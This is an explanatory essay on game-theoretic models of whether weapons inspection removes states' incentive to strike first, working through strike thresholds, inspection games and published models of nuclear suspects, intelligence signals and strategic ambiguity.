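# Whether Inspection Removes the Incentive to Strike First When States Are Uncertain About Each Other

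## Striking first and what inspection can change

A state that suspects a rival of building a dangerous weapon can attack before the weapon exists, perhaps before it knows whether its suspicion is right. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981 on that reasoning. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq turned out not to have. Inspection, in which outsiders examine a state's sites or records with its consent, is another way to deal with the suspicion. Nuclear inspectors usually come from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog.

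Inspection can remove the reason to attack a state by showing that it is not building a suspected weapon, but whether it does depends on what the attacker feared, how much harm a mistake would do and how the suspected state responds. Most of the tools for analysing this problem come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices. The precise results mostly concern nuclear programmes, but a similar problem arises for any capability, including advanced AI, that one state can develop in secret and another would rather destroy than face.

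### Preemptive and preventive strikes

A state may strike first preemptively, because it believes its rival is about to attack, or preventively, to stop the rival from gaining a capability that would be dangerous later. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, describes the preemptive motive as the wish to strike "first rather than second" and the preventive motive as the wish to fight "sooner rather than later". Its standard example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967, which it describes as arguably the only unambiguously preemptive war of the previous hundred years. It classes the Osirak strike and the 2003 invasion of Iraq as preventive.

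In public debate, people often use "preemptive" for both preemptive and preventive attacks. When Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, its defence ministry announced a "preemptive strike", according to NewsX's *Iran-US-Israel War*. *Katz Says Israel Could Launch a 'Pre-Emptive' Attack on Iran* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in July the defence minister, Israel Katz, applied the same word to both of Israel's recent attacks on Iran. An analyst quoted in TRT World's *From Iraq to Iran* (2026) called the label a fiction, since Iran was in nuclear talks and had given no sign of preparing an attack. Insofar as the purpose was to stop a future Iranian bomb, the attack was preventive. The label matters because, as RAND notes, international law accepts truly preemptive attacks as self-defence but usually not preventive ones, which makes preventive attacks more politically damaging.

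Iran also figures in a case of preemption in the strict sense. Stephen reported in *Israel was ‘a step away’ from attacking Iran* that Israeli security officials feared their own war preparations might provoke Iran into attacking first. An Iranian government in that position would be asking whether Israeli aircraft were about to take off, not what weapons Israel might own in five years.

A state that fears an imminent attack needs different evidence from one considering a preventive strike. In the first case, the relevant forces already exist and the hard part is judging intentions, since visible preparations do not always mean that a state has committed itself to war. Warning of mobilisation helps here, but inspectors at an enrichment plant cannot see what orders the air force has. A state considering a preventive strike has to forecast capabilities that do not yet exist. Inspection of weapons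 programmes bears directly on that forecast, for example by measuring how much uranium the plant holds.

Even some preventive fears cannot be resolved by inspection. In 1914 German leaders believed that industrialisation would soon make Russia too powerful to defeat. RAND points out that they overestimated Russia's growth, but inspecting Russian arsenals would not have settled the question. Inspection is most likely to help when the fear concerns a particular programme at physical sites.

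### The strike threshold

Let *p* be the probability, in the attacker's judgement, that the rival is building the feared weapon. If the rival is building nothing, an attack on it is a mistaken strike, which leaves the attacker worse off by an amount *K* than if it had held back. *K* includes military losses, retaliation and damage to the attacker's standing. If the rival is building, the attack leaves the attacker better off by *G* than if it had left the programme alone. The expected gain from striking is *pG* and the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*K*, so attacking pays when

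*pG* > (1 − *p*)*K*, or equivalently *p* > *K*/(*K* + *G*).

The fraction on the right is the strike threshold: the probability of building above which attacking is better for the attacker than waiting.

*Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder* (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2017) analyses a game in which the suspected state may open its sites, and gives a numerical example that fits this formula. The attacker's payoffs run from 0, when the rival keeps a bomb, to 1, when there is neither a bomb nor an attack. The attacker gets 0.2 from a mistaken strike and 0.7 from destroying a real bomb. So *K* = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, *G* = 0.7 − 0 = 0.7, and the threshold is 0.8/1.5, or about 0.53. To prefer striking, the attacker must think the programme is at least slightly more likely than not to be real.

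| | *K* | *G* | Strike threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoffs from Jelnov and colleagues | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.53 |
| Cheap mistake, large gain | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Same *K* as in the first row, much higher stakes | 0.8 | 7.2 | 0.10 |

The threshold depends only on the ratio of *G* to *K*, so it is the same in the last two rows. In the second row, it falls mostly because a mistaken strike does the attacker less harm. In the third row, that harm is unchanged and only the danger that a strike would remove is greater, but the threshold falls just as far. At a threshold of 0.10, an attacker will strike a rival it thinks is probably innocent, as long as it puts the chance that the rival is not innocent above 10%.

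RAND reaches the same conclusion without the algebra, arguing that a large enough advantage from attacking can make a strike attractive even when the threat is quite uncertain. Its example is again Osirak, where Israel's government was not certain that deterrence would fail against a nuclear-armed Iraq, but the consequences if it did were extreme. High stakes like these make inspectors' work harder because they lower the attacker's threshold. Moderately good evidence may be enough to reassure an attacker whose threshold is 0.53, but an attacker with a threshold of 0.10 needs something close to proof.

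### What inspection can alter

In the formula, *p* and *G* are fixed and the attacker must strike now or never. Inspection can change all three conditions through four quantities.

The most obvious thing inspection can change is the attacker's belief about its rival. Without access to sites, an attacker must rely on its own intelligence and on what it already believed. For example, after Iran's nuclear facilities were bombed in June 2025, the IAEA reported that it could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment or how much uranium remained at the affected sites, according to NewsX. In October 2026 Iran was still refusing access to the damaged facilities, and the agency referred Iran's file to the UN Security Council, according to International Business Times' *UN Nuclear Watchdog Referred Iran's File to Security Council* (2026).

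Better access would not remove every doubt. RAND distinguishes uncertainty caused by poor information from uncertainty about a future that nobody has yet decided. Inspectors can reduce the first kind, but they cannot find out whether a government will build a weapon, or whom it will threaten with it, if the government has not yet decided.

Inspection can also reduce the rival's incentive to build. A state that expects inspectors to catch it has less reason to begin, so the prospect of inspection can lower the true probability of a programme before anyone has visited a site. The size of this effect depends on the chance of detection and the consequences of being caught.

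Inspection can also reduce the gain from striking now by providing warning time. Suppose inspectors would have a nine-in-ten chance of exposing a real programme while the attacker could still destroy it as effectively as today. Striking now instead of waiting would then gain the attacker only a tenth of the original *G*. With *K* = 0.8, *G* drops from 0.7 to 0.07 and the threshold for striking rises from 0.53 to 0.92. The attacker can then wait even if it is as suspicious as before. A closing window for an effective strike lowers the threshold, and Israel believed in 1981 that it faced such a window at Osirak.

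The fourth quantity is what the attacker knows about targets, and inspection can make an attack more attractive by adding to that knowledge. If an attacker has only an even chance of finding and destroying a real programme, and a failed strike does it no extra harm, *G* is halved. In the example, *G* falls to 0.35 and the threshold rises to 0.70. If inspectors then established exactly where the equipment is, the threshold would fall back to 0.53, even if no one had become more convinced that the programme exists.

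The IAEA report on Iran contained information of this kind. According to the report, some of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, not far below the 90% needed for weapons, was stored in an underground section of the nuclear site at Isfahan. NewsX noted that the agency had never before publicly identified a storage location for such material. Israel and the US may have learned little from this, since their forces had already struck the entrance to the tunnels there. The case shows that verification and targeting can draw on the same facts, but it does not show that the report made a strike more likely.

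### Types, and what a refusal reveals

So far we have treated the rival's behaviour only as a probability, but the rival chooses whether to build and whether to let inspectors in, and it takes the attacker into account. The attacker may not know what the rival wants or can do. Game theorists call this incomplete information, and they model it by assuming that a player may be one of several types, each with its own private characteristics. For example, one government would lose little by admitting inspectors, while another that looks identical from outside would lose face at home or expose a weakness to its neighbours.

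An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In a separating equilibrium, different types of player act differently, so their actions reveal their types. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike, so an observer learns nothing about a player's type from its action.

Suppose, for example, that the suspected state is equally likely to find inspection a light burden or a heavy one. The light-burden type never builds, and the heavy-burden type builds with probability 0.6, so the attacker should initially put the probability of building at 0.30. If both types refuse inspection, the attacker learns nothing from a refusal, and its estimate stays at 0.30, below the threshold of 0.53. Now suppose the light-burden type opens, meaning it accepts full inspection and so proves that it is not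 building. The attacker's estimate for a state that opens falls to zero, but a state that refuses must now be the heavy-burden type, so the estimate for it doubles to 0.60, which is above the threshold.

So the reassurance that one type provides can endanger the costly type, including in the four cases out of ten in which the costly type has built nothing. These figures assume that the decision to build is fixed. But a state that expected to be attacked for refusing inspection might well build less often, and the analysis has to let both sides choose at the same time to account for that.

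### Why neither side can settle on a certain action

When both sides choose, there may be no stable outcome in which each takes one action with certainty. The standard example is the inspection game, in which an inspector decides whether to make a costly visit while a state decides whether to break a rule. According to *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002), the game grew out of the analysis of arms control in the 1960s. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the inspector's first in each cell.

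| | State complies | State violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1, 0 | −1, −3 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |

If the state is sure to comply, the inspector saves the cost of a visit by staying away. But if the inspector is sure to stay away, the state gains by violating. If the state is sure to violate, the inspector visits, and if the inspector is sure to visit, the state complies, which starts the cycle again. In *Nobody's Innocent*, Buechel, Emrich and Pohlkamp (2014) find the same cycle in sport, where athletes want to dope undetected and the testing body wants to catch dopers without wasting tests on clean athletes.

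The solution is a mixed strategy, which assigns positive probability to more than one action. An equilibrium almost always exists if such strategies are allowed (Rasmusen, 2005). Each side must randomise so that the other is indifferent between its two actions. If the inspector visits with probability *x*, the state gets 2(1 − *x*) − 3*x* on average from violating and 0 from complying, so *x* = 0.4. If the state violates with probability *y*, the inspector loses 5*y* on average by staying away and 1 by visiting, so *y* = 0.2.

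Each side's probability depends on the other side's payoffs. If the state's loss when caught rises from 3 to 8, the inspector needs to visit only a fifth of the time, but the state still violates with probability 0.2. Halving the cost of a visit lowers the probability of a violation to 0.1, but it does not reach zero while visits cost anything.

Violations can fall to zero if the inspector can bind itself in advance. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2016) analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer period. If the inspector commits to a randomised schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain. In the small game above, a binding promise to visit with a probability just over 0.4 would be enough. Whether inspection eliminates violations or only makes them rarer can therefore depend on the inspector's power to commit, even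 if the quality of the inspections stays the same.

If a state were certain to attack every rival that kept its sites closed, those rivals would have reason not to build weapons, and the state would then be attacking rivals that had built nothing. If it were certain never to attack, they would build. In equilibrium, the state can therefore attack with a probability between zero and one, and some of its strikes can be mistaken. Jelnov and colleagues note that the attacker has to act without knowing whether its rival has built weapons, whereas the inspector in an ordinary inspection game can find out for certain whether the agent broke the rules before punishing it.

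Inspection could bring that probability of attack to zero, reduce it, or leave it unchanged. The effect may differ between a state that opens its sites and one that keeps them closed.

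## A model of a suspected state that may open its sites

In the game that Jelnov and colleagues analyse, a state that opens its sites is safe from attack, but one that keeps them closed is as likely to be attacked as it would be if no state could open, however many others accept inspection. A less expected result is that states that would have opened their sites stop doing so as the attacker's intelligence improves.

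### Moves and payoffs

The players are a suspect, which would like to have a nuclear bomb, and an attacker, which wants to prevent that. The suspect moves first and in secret. It can build a bomb, refrain from building but keep its sites closed, or refrain and open them. Any programme within a year or two of a finished weapon counts as building. Opening the sites proves that there is no bomb, so the attacker does not strike and the game ends. If the sites stay closed, the attacker chooses whether to strike. A strike always destroys the bomb if there is one.

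In each cell below, the suspect's payoff comes first.

| | Attacker holds back | Attacker strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect builds | 1, 0 | 0, *w*₂ |
| Suspect does not build, stays closed | *w*₁, 1 | *r*₁, *r*₂ |
| Suspect does not build, opens | *w*₁ − *c*, 1 | does not arise |

All of these payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and each *r* is smaller than the corresponding *w*. The suspect's best outcome is a bomb that nobody attacks, and its worst is a bomb that the attacker destroys. Without a bomb, the suspect gets *w*₁ if it is left in peace and *r*₁ if it is attacked by mistake, so a mistaken strike lowers its payoff by *w*₁ − *r*₁. This ordering rules out suspects that want to be attacked. *Confronting an enemy with unknown preferences*, a later paper also by Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, adds such suspects.

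Inspection makes the suspect lose *c*, mainly in standing at home and abroad. The suspect is one of two types, and the attacker knows how common each type is but not which one it faces. For the low-cost type, *c* is smaller than *w*₁ − *r*₁, so it would rather open its sites than suffer a mistaken strike. For the high-cost type, *c* is larger, so it would rather suffer the strike. The paper's example of the high-cost type is Saddam Hussein's regime in 2003.

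The high-cost type therefore never opens its sites, even if it has nothing to hide and is certain that a strike is coming. Much of what follows depends on this strong assumption.

The paper's numerical example sets *w*₁ = 0.15 and *r*₁ = 0.1, so the suspect loses 0.05 from a mistaken strike. Nine suspects in ten are high-cost, and the low-cost type has an inspection cost of 0.015. The attacker's payoffs are *r*₂ = 0.2 and *w*₂ = 0.7, which give the strike threshold of 0.53 from the previous section.

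### The attacker has no intelligence

Suppose the attacker has no evidence of its own about what a closed state is doing. As in the inspection game, neither side can settle on one action with certainty, so a closed suspect must be indifferent between building and not building. Let *q* be the probability that the attacker strikes a closed state. Building gives the suspect 1 − *q* on average, because it keeps its bomb only if no strike comes. Not building gives it *r*₁*q* + *w*₁(1 − *q*). The two are equal when

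*q* = (1 − *w*₁)/(1 − *w*₁ + *r*₁).

In the example, this probability is 0.85/0.95, or about 0.89. It is so high because peace without a bomb is worth only 0.15 to the suspect, which makes building one better than refraining unless a strike is very likely.

The attacker must also be indifferent between striking and not striking, which happens when the probability that a closed state is building equals the strike threshold of 53%. The remaining 47% of closed states are not building, so 47% of strikes on closed states are mistaken.

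Opening does not appear anywhere in the calculation of *q*. It only offers the suspect a way out of the game, and the low-cost type takes it if the price is right. An innocent suspect that stays closed loses *w*₁ − *r*₁ with probability *q*, so opening is better for it when

*c* < *q*(*w*₁ − *r*₁).

A closed suspect does equally well whether it builds or stays innocent, so opening need only be compared with staying closed and innocent. In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.045, well above the low-cost type's cost of 0.015, so the low-cost type opens. The attacker strikes the remaining 90% of suspects with the same probability as before, and the overall probability of attack falls from 0.89 to 0.81.

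So in this version of the model, inspection protects only the states that accept it. If half of all suspects were low-cost and therefore accepted inspection, a state that refused would still face a 0.89 probability of attack, the same as when nine in ten refuse. The overall probability of attack would be 0.45, and it would fall to zero if all suspects were low-cost.

The high-cost type can adjust how often it builds, unlike in the previous section's example of a refusal. Once the low-cost type has opened, the high-cost type builds with probability 0.53, which keeps the attacker indifferent between striking and not striking, and the probability of a strike on a closed state does not change. A state that refuses to open is therefore no more or less likely to be struck because other states have opened.

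The formula for *q* contains only the suspect's payoffs, so the attacker would still strike 89% of closed states if other governments agreed to punish mistaken strikes more heavily and *r*₂ fell from 0.2 to 0. But the building rate would rise from 53% to 59%, along with the strike threshold.

Reducing what a state loses by opening its sites is more promising, for example by protecting military secrets unrelated to the suspected programme. But the loss has to fall far enough. A state that would lose 0.048 by opening would rather do so than face a certain strike, in which it would lose 0.05. It still stays closed, because there is about a one-in-ten chance that the attacker will hold back.

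### Adding an intelligence signal

Jelnov and colleagues then give the attacker an intelligence signal about each closed state. The signal is either an alarm, indicating a bomb, or an all-clear, indicating none. Its precision, *α*, is the probability that it is correct. This lies between one half, where the signal is worthless, and one. Both sides know *α*, and the suspect cannot influence the signal.

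The obvious policy for the attacker is to follow the signal, striking after an alarm and holding back after an all-clear. Against an attacker that does this, a builder keeps its bomb only if the signal misses it, so building gives the suspect 1 − *α*. Not building gives it *αw*₁ + (1 − *α*)*r*₁. These are equal at the precision

*ᾱ* = (1 − *r*₁)/(1 − *r*₁ + *w*₁).

When the signal's precision is below this threshold, a closed state does better by building if the attacker strikes after every alarm and never after an all-clear. Every closed state would then build, and the attacker would be wrong to believe any all-clear. In equilibrium, the attacker therefore strikes after every alarm and also after some all-clears, which makes refraining as attractive as building. The paper calls such equilibria aggressive.

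Above the dividing precision, the signal detects so many builders that building is not worthwhile against an attacker that follows the signal. But if no one built, every alarm would be false, and the attacker would be wrong to strike after any of them. So in these non-aggressive equilibria, the attacker never strikes after an all-clear and strikes after only some alarms.

In the model, a less accurate signal makes the attacker more willing to strike, because the attacker knows that poor intelligence encourages the suspect to build.

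Aggressive equilibria occur only if the suspect wants the bomb strongly enough. The dividing precision is above one half only if *w*₁ + *r*₁ is less than 1. The paper explains this condition in terms of regret. A suspect that did not build and was not struck has missed a gain of 1 − *w*₁. A suspect that built and lost its bomb to a strike would have been better off by *r*₁ if it had not built. If the second regret is at least as large as the first, the equilibrium is non-aggressive at every precision.

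### The paper's example, recomputed

The paper works through its example at a precision of 0.8. It gives 0.818 for the dividing precision and 0.333 for the inspection cost below which the low-cost type opens its sites, but its own formulas give 0.857 and 0.025. If *w*₁ were 0.2 instead of 0.15, the formulas would give 0.818 and 0.033, so the printed 0.333 probably also has a misplaced decimal point. A threshold of 0.333 cannot be right in any case, because no suspect would accept an inspection cost of 0.333 to avoid a loss of 0.05 from a strike.

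The errors do not change which equilibrium applies. A precision of 0.8 is below both 0.818 and 0.857, so the equilibrium is aggressive. The low-cost type's cost of 0.015 is below both versions of the opening threshold, so that type opens its sites.

Let *y* be the probability that the attacker strikes after an all-clear. A builder keeps its bomb only if the signal misses it and the attacker holds back, so its expected payoff is 0.2(1 − *y*). An innocent closed state gets 0.1, plus 0.05 if the signal clears it and the attacker holds back, so its expected payoff is 0.1 + 0.04(1 − *y*). Setting these payoffs equal gives *y* = 0.375. So when a closed state has built nothing and the attacker's intelligence correctly indicates this, the attacker still strikes 37.5% of the time.

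The attacker does not know that the all-clear is correct, and it has good reason for doubt. It is indifferent after an all-clear only if 53% of the states that produce one are building. Since the signal clears a builder only one time in five, that requires a very high rate of building, about 82%. Take 1,000 closed states:

| | States | Alarms | All-clears | Strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 821 | 656 | 164 | 718 |
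| Not building | 179 | 36 | 144 | 90 |
| Total | 1,000 | 692 | 308 | 808 |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals.)

The attacker strikes all 692 states that set off an alarm and 115 of the 308 that do not. About 11% of these strikes are mistaken. Suspects that lose little by opening their sites have already done so, so the overall probability of attack is 90% of 0.808, or 0.73. If opening were impossible, it would be 0.81.

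The 37.5% figure is the paper's most striking result, but it describes a fairly rare situation. About 5% of all suspects are innocent states that are attacked after a correct all-clear. The share is low because suspects with the preferences in this example usually build, so few are innocent, and some of those open their sites.

When the suspect can open its sites, giving the attacker a signal with a precision of 0.8, rather than no intelligence, lowers the probability of attack from 0.81 to 0.73 but raises the probability that the suspect builds from 0.48 to 0.74. The chance that a bomb is built and survives rises from about 5% to 9%. The attacker's expected payoff still rises from 0.52 to 0.65, mainly because the attacker makes far fewer mistaken strikes.

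These numbers also depend heavily on how much the suspect wants a bomb. If *w*₁ were 0.7 and *r*₁ were 0.4, the suspect would be fairly content without one. With the example's other values unchanged and high-cost types still unwilling to open, the attack probability at a precision of 0.8 would then be about 0.12. The figure of 0.73 is for a suspect close to desperate for a bomb and does not apply to suspected states in general.

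### How better intelligence displaces inspection

The rule for opening has the same form as before. A low-cost suspect opens if its inspection cost is smaller than the harm from a mistaken strike multiplied by the probability that an innocent closed state suffers one. Better intelligence reduces that probability from 0.89 without any signal to 0.50 at a precision of 0.8 and 0.045 at 0.95. The highest inspection cost at which a suspect opens falls in proportion, from 0.045 to 0.025 and then to 0.002.

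An accurate signal clears most innocent states even if they stay closed. Opening their sites would clear them completely, but they would then bear the inspection cost. For any positive inspection cost, no suspect opens once the signal is precise enough.

In the example, the low-cost type stops opening its sites when the precision of the attacker's intelligence reaches about 0.84. A slight improvement in intelligence at that point raises the overall probability of an attack from 0.71 to 0.78. This is because the low-cost type, a tenth of suspects, was safe while it opened its sites but now stays closed and, like other closed states, often builds. Jelnov and colleagues write that no player's expected payoff falls as precision rises. That is true below and above the threshold, but the attacker's payoff drops from 0.67 to 0.63 when the low-cost type closes its sites.

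A larger change occurs at the dividing precision of 0.857, where the equilibrium switches from aggressive to non-aggressive. The share of suspects that build drops from 87% to 16%, and the probability of attack drops from 0.77 to 0.26. The drop is sudden partly because every suspect in this simple model has the same payoffs from building, so they all become indifferent about building at the same precision. If suspects differed in how much they wanted a bomb, the decline would probably be more gradual.

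At a precision of 0.95, no suspect opens its sites and only about 6% of suspects build. The attacker strikes after 90% of alarms and never after an all-clear. The overall probability of attack is about 0.09, exactly the same as it would be if opening were impossible.

About 47% of the attacks that remain are mistaken, even though the signal is right 95% of the time, because so few states build. Out of 1,000 suspects, 57 build and 943 do not. The signal correctly raises the alarm for 54 of the builders and wrongly raises it for 47 of the others. An attacker that sees an alarm therefore knows that it is only slightly more likely to be true than false.

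The table below gives the results for all suspects together. The last column is the probability that a suspect has built nothing and suffers a strike anyway.

| Precision of the signal | Can suspects open? | Suspect builds | Attack | Share of attacks that are mistaken | Mistaken strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | No | 0.53 | 0.89 | 47% | 0.42 |
| No signal | Yes, low-cost type does | 0.48 | 0.81 | 47% | 0.38 |
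| 0.80 | No | 0.82 | 0.81 | 11% | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | Yes, low-cost type does | 0.74 | 0.73 | 11% | 0.08 |
| 0.95 | Yes or no, nobody opens | 0.06 | 0.09 | 47% | 0.04 |

(The paper's formula for mistaken attacks at high precision contains a misprint, an extra *r*₁ in the denominator. The last row uses the version that follows from the paper's proof.)

The share of attacks that are mistaken is a poor measure of the overall outcome. It is lowest at a precision of 0.8, where most suspects build, leaving few innocent states to attack. At 0.95, nearly half of all attacks are mistaken, but a suspect is half as likely to suffer a mistaken attack as at 0.8.

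In the table, allowing suspects to open their sites lowers the probability of attack by 0.09 with no signal and by 0.08 at a signal precision of 0.8, in both cases because a tenth of suspects accept. Raising the precision from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers it by 0.64. With these payoffs and so few willing suspects, improving the attacker's intelligence prevents far more attacks than offering inspection. The balance would be different if many suspects lost little by opening.

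A suspect that keeps its sites closed also gains when the attacker has better intelligence. In the example, its expected payoff is 0.105 when the attacker has no signal, 0.125 when the signal's precision is 0.8, and 0.148 when it is 0.95. Jelnov and colleagues conclude that a suspect would benefit from improving the attacker's intelligence, for example by leaking information, which may not cause the political harm of formal inspection.

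### If the suspect does not know the precision

The advice to leak depends on both sides knowing how precise the attacker's intelligence is, which governments usually hide from their rivals. In *Attacking a Nuclear Facility with a Noisy Intelligence and Signal Disruption*, Biran, Ma and Tauman (2019) analyse a game with the same payoffs in which only the attacker knows this precision. The suspect can also jam the signal, but their formulas cover the case without jamming.

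In their worked case, the suspect knows only that the attacker's precision is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1. With the payoffs from the 2017 example and no jamming, their formulas give an opening threshold of about 0.020, so the low-cost type, whose cost is 0.015, still opens. An attacker whose precision is below about 0.64 strikes every closed state. Otherwise, it follows the signal. An attacker with a precision of 0.8 would therefore never strike after an all-clear, whereas in the original model it strikes after an all-clear 37.5% of the time.

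Some attacks still follow a correct all-clear. About 28% of possible attackers have intelligence with a precision below 0.64, and they ignore the all-clear. An innocent closed state still has a 41% chance of being struck, compared with 50% when both sides know that the precision is 0.8. The original finding that correct intelligence does not always protect the innocent still holds, but the danger now comes only from attackers with poor intelligence.

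The attacker in this version never randomises. It has a definite plan whatever its precision, and its behaviour looks random to the suspect only because the suspect does not know that precision. The model therefore also avoids a common objection to mixed strategies, that governments do not decide at random whether to go to war.

When only the attacker knows how precise its intelligence is, the suspect no longer always benefits from that intelligence being better. Ma and Biran (2023), in *Attacking a nuclear facility*, identify this as the main difference that private knowledge of the precision makes. With the same numbers, a closed suspect's average payoff is 0.28 against an attacker with a precision just above 0.64, but only 0.08 against one with a precision of 0.95. The suspect cannot tell the two attackers apart, so it builds at the same rate against both, and the better-informed attacker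 catches it more often. In the original model, good intelligence helped the suspect because both sides knew it was good, which discouraged building and made the attacker more cautious. A leak to the attacker would not have this effect if the suspect could not see that the attacker had received it.

### If the attacker can wait

In the 2017 model, the attacker makes only one decision. It cannot watch for another year, and a suspect that opens its sites settles the matter permanently. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) drops this assumption. In its model, one state can invest in a nuclear programme over time while another imperfectly observes its progress. If the two states have not agreed a deal, the observer waits until a weapon seems imminent and then attacks. The outcome depends partly on chance, since the programme may advance suddenly and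 the observer may find out late. The model produces crises over suspected progress, bombs that surprise the observer, and wars that may be mistaken.

A suspicious attacker that expects another chance has less reason to strike today, so the very high attack rates in the 2017 example are less plausible as a description of any one moment. But the attacker still has to decide at some point whether a weapon is imminent.

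In a longer contest, a suspect also gains less from opening its sites. A single inspection makes it permanently safe in the one-decision model, but here an inspection shows only that the suspect had no bomb at the time. The suspect could close its sites again and start to build one. To stay safe, it would have to keep its sites open and bear the burden of inspection repeatedly, so fewer suspects might find opening worthwhile.

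### If a strike can fail

Jelnov and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may not be sure of destroying the weapons, but they assume that an attack always works. Ma, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2023), in *Deterrence Games and the Disruption of Information*, also find that more accurate intelligence makes an attack less likely, in a game where the suspect may be able to jam the signal. Both papers assume a single decision and an attack that always works, so their agreement is not evidence that these assumptions are safe. Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, describes governments as having considered military force to delay proliferation, which is a more modest aim than ending it.

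The outcome in the example depends heavily on how well strikes work. Suppose a strike destroys a real bomb only half the time, and a bomb that survives is worth as much to the suspect as one that was never attacked. Building then gives the suspect at least 0.5 on average, even if a strike is certain. Not building gives it at most 0.15, and opening gives the low-cost type 0.135, so every suspect builds and none opens. The attacker always strikes, because striking a builder gives it 0.35 on average and leaving it alone gives it nothing.

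Better intelligence makes no difference in this case, because even a perfect signal could only confirm what the attacker already expects. With these payoffs, the threat of a strike can deter a suspect from building only if the strike would succeed at least 85% of the time. A suspect that valued peace more highly would be easier to deter. Still, the model's results on inspection apply only if the threat of attack is strong enough to make not building attractive, and the threat of a strike that would only delay the programme may not be strong enough.

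### If the suspect cannot respond

The finding that better intelligence makes the attacker more cautious also depends on the suspect's freedom to choose whether to build. In the model, the suspect knows how good the signal is before it makes that choice, and a better signal leads it to build less. *Intelligence on Weapons*, an unfinished draft by the same authors (Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser, 2016), considers a suspect without that freedom. The suspect either is close to being able to build a bomb or is not, and it can no longer change which. The attacker demands inspection only after an alarm, and it can offer the suspect a reward for agreeing.

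If inspection badly harms even an innocent state, and the attacker would lose a lot by offering a reward large enough to make the state accept it, there is an equilibrium in which every suspect refuses inspection and the attacker always strikes after an alarm. This equilibrium requires the attacker to be confident enough after the alarm that the suspect is guilty. A more accurate alarm is stronger evidence of guilt, so a sufficiently accurate one always meets this requirement. An innocent state that sets off a false alarm then has no protection.

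The two games may describe different stages of a programme. Early on, a government that learns how closely its rival is watching can decide not to build a bomb, so good intelligence can prevent both the bomb and the attack. That option is not available to a government that has already built one or cannot undo what makes it look guilty.

The draft also describes how a reward could overcome the high-cost type's refusal. If the reward costs the attacker little enough relative to the danger it fears, there are equilibria in which the attacker pays and every suspect opens. In the 2017 model, a suspect that opens gains only that the attacker leaves it alone, and the high-cost type values that too little to accept. A payment that covered the difference would make this type willing to open, and the attacker would no longer have a reason to strike it.

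## States that gain from doubt or from being attacked

In the previous section's model, an innocent suspect keeps its sites closed only because inspection would be too burdensome. States have at least two other reasons to refuse. A weak state may want its rivals to wonder whether it is armed, or it may want an attack that it can denounce as unjustified. Making inspection less burdensome would not persuade a state with either motive to open its sites.

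### Doubt as a substitute for weapons

*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) analyses a game between a big power and a small power that may be trying to acquire advanced weapons. The big power may be tempted to attack a defenceless rival but not an armed one, so a small power that proves it has no weapons may invite an attack.

The small power starts unarmed. It can invest *k* in a weapons programme, which succeeds with probability *σ*. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes. Admitting them reduces its payoff only slightly. Finally, the big power decides whether to attack. In each cell below, the big power's payoff comes first.

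| | Small power is armed | Small power is unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| Big power attacks | *a* − *c*, *γ* − *h* | *a*, −*h* |
| Big power holds back | −*d*, 0 | 0, 0 |

An attack harms the small power by *h*, which weapons reduce by *γ*. The big power loses an extra *c* if it fights an armed rival, and loses *d* if it leaves the rival armed. *d* is much larger if the small power is what the paper calls a "crazy" type, which might share its weapons with terrorists. The crazy type also gets some benefit from owning weapons in peacetime. Inspectors can find weapons but cannot tell which type owns them.

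Only the big power knows *a*, its gain from attacking. A big power with a negative *a* is a dove and never attacks. One with a very high *a* is a hawk and normally attacks whether or not its rival is armed. One with an *a* in between is an opportunist, which attacks a rival it knows to be unarmed but doesn't attack an armed rival unless it has special reason to think that rival is crazy.

If small powers' weapons are always disclosed, an armed small power has to fear only hawks, while an unarmed one also has to fear opportunists. Every small power therefore invests in weapons unless they are too expensive. But if small powers refuse inspection whether or not they are armed, an opportunist cannot tell whether an attack would be easy. Some opportunists hold back, so unarmed small powers get some protection without paying for weapons. Baliga and Sjöström call this "deterrence by doubt".

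The doubt needs some basis in fact. If no small power invested in weapons, opportunists would attack all of them, so in equilibrium some do invest. Armed states must also keep quiet about their weapons, and they do because the big power would take a state that displayed them for the crazy type. That inference is reasonable in the model because the crazy type has more to gain from avoiding a war.

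Full disclosure is always an equilibrium too, and the model does not predict which of the two will occur.

### Fewer weapons, but sometimes more attacks

For a normal small power, weapons are useful only if an attack comes. Investing then saves it *γ* with probability *σ*, so it is indifferent about investing when the probability of attack equals

*κ* = *k*/(*σγ*).

If doubt leads normal states to invest only some of the time, the probability of attack must equal *κ*. As in the previous section, this probability depends on the suspect's payoffs. Making weapons more expensive reduces arming but raises the probability of attack, because opportunists have less to fear from a closed state.

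Baliga and Sjöström focus on arming and on each side's payoffs, but their formulas also give the probability of attack. Suppose that half of all programmes succeed and that one small power in ten is crazy. Of the possible big powers, 20% are doves, 10% are hawks and 70% are opportunists. (The other values are *c* = 1, *d* = 0.2 for a normal rival and 2.2 for a crazy one, and *h* = 1.25*γ*. An opportunist's *a* then lies between 0 and 0.6.)

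| | Small power invests | Big power attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| No disclosure, *κ* = 0.6, opportunists' gains spread evenly | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| No disclosure, *κ* = 0.3, most opportunists weakly tempted | 0.46 | 0.30 |

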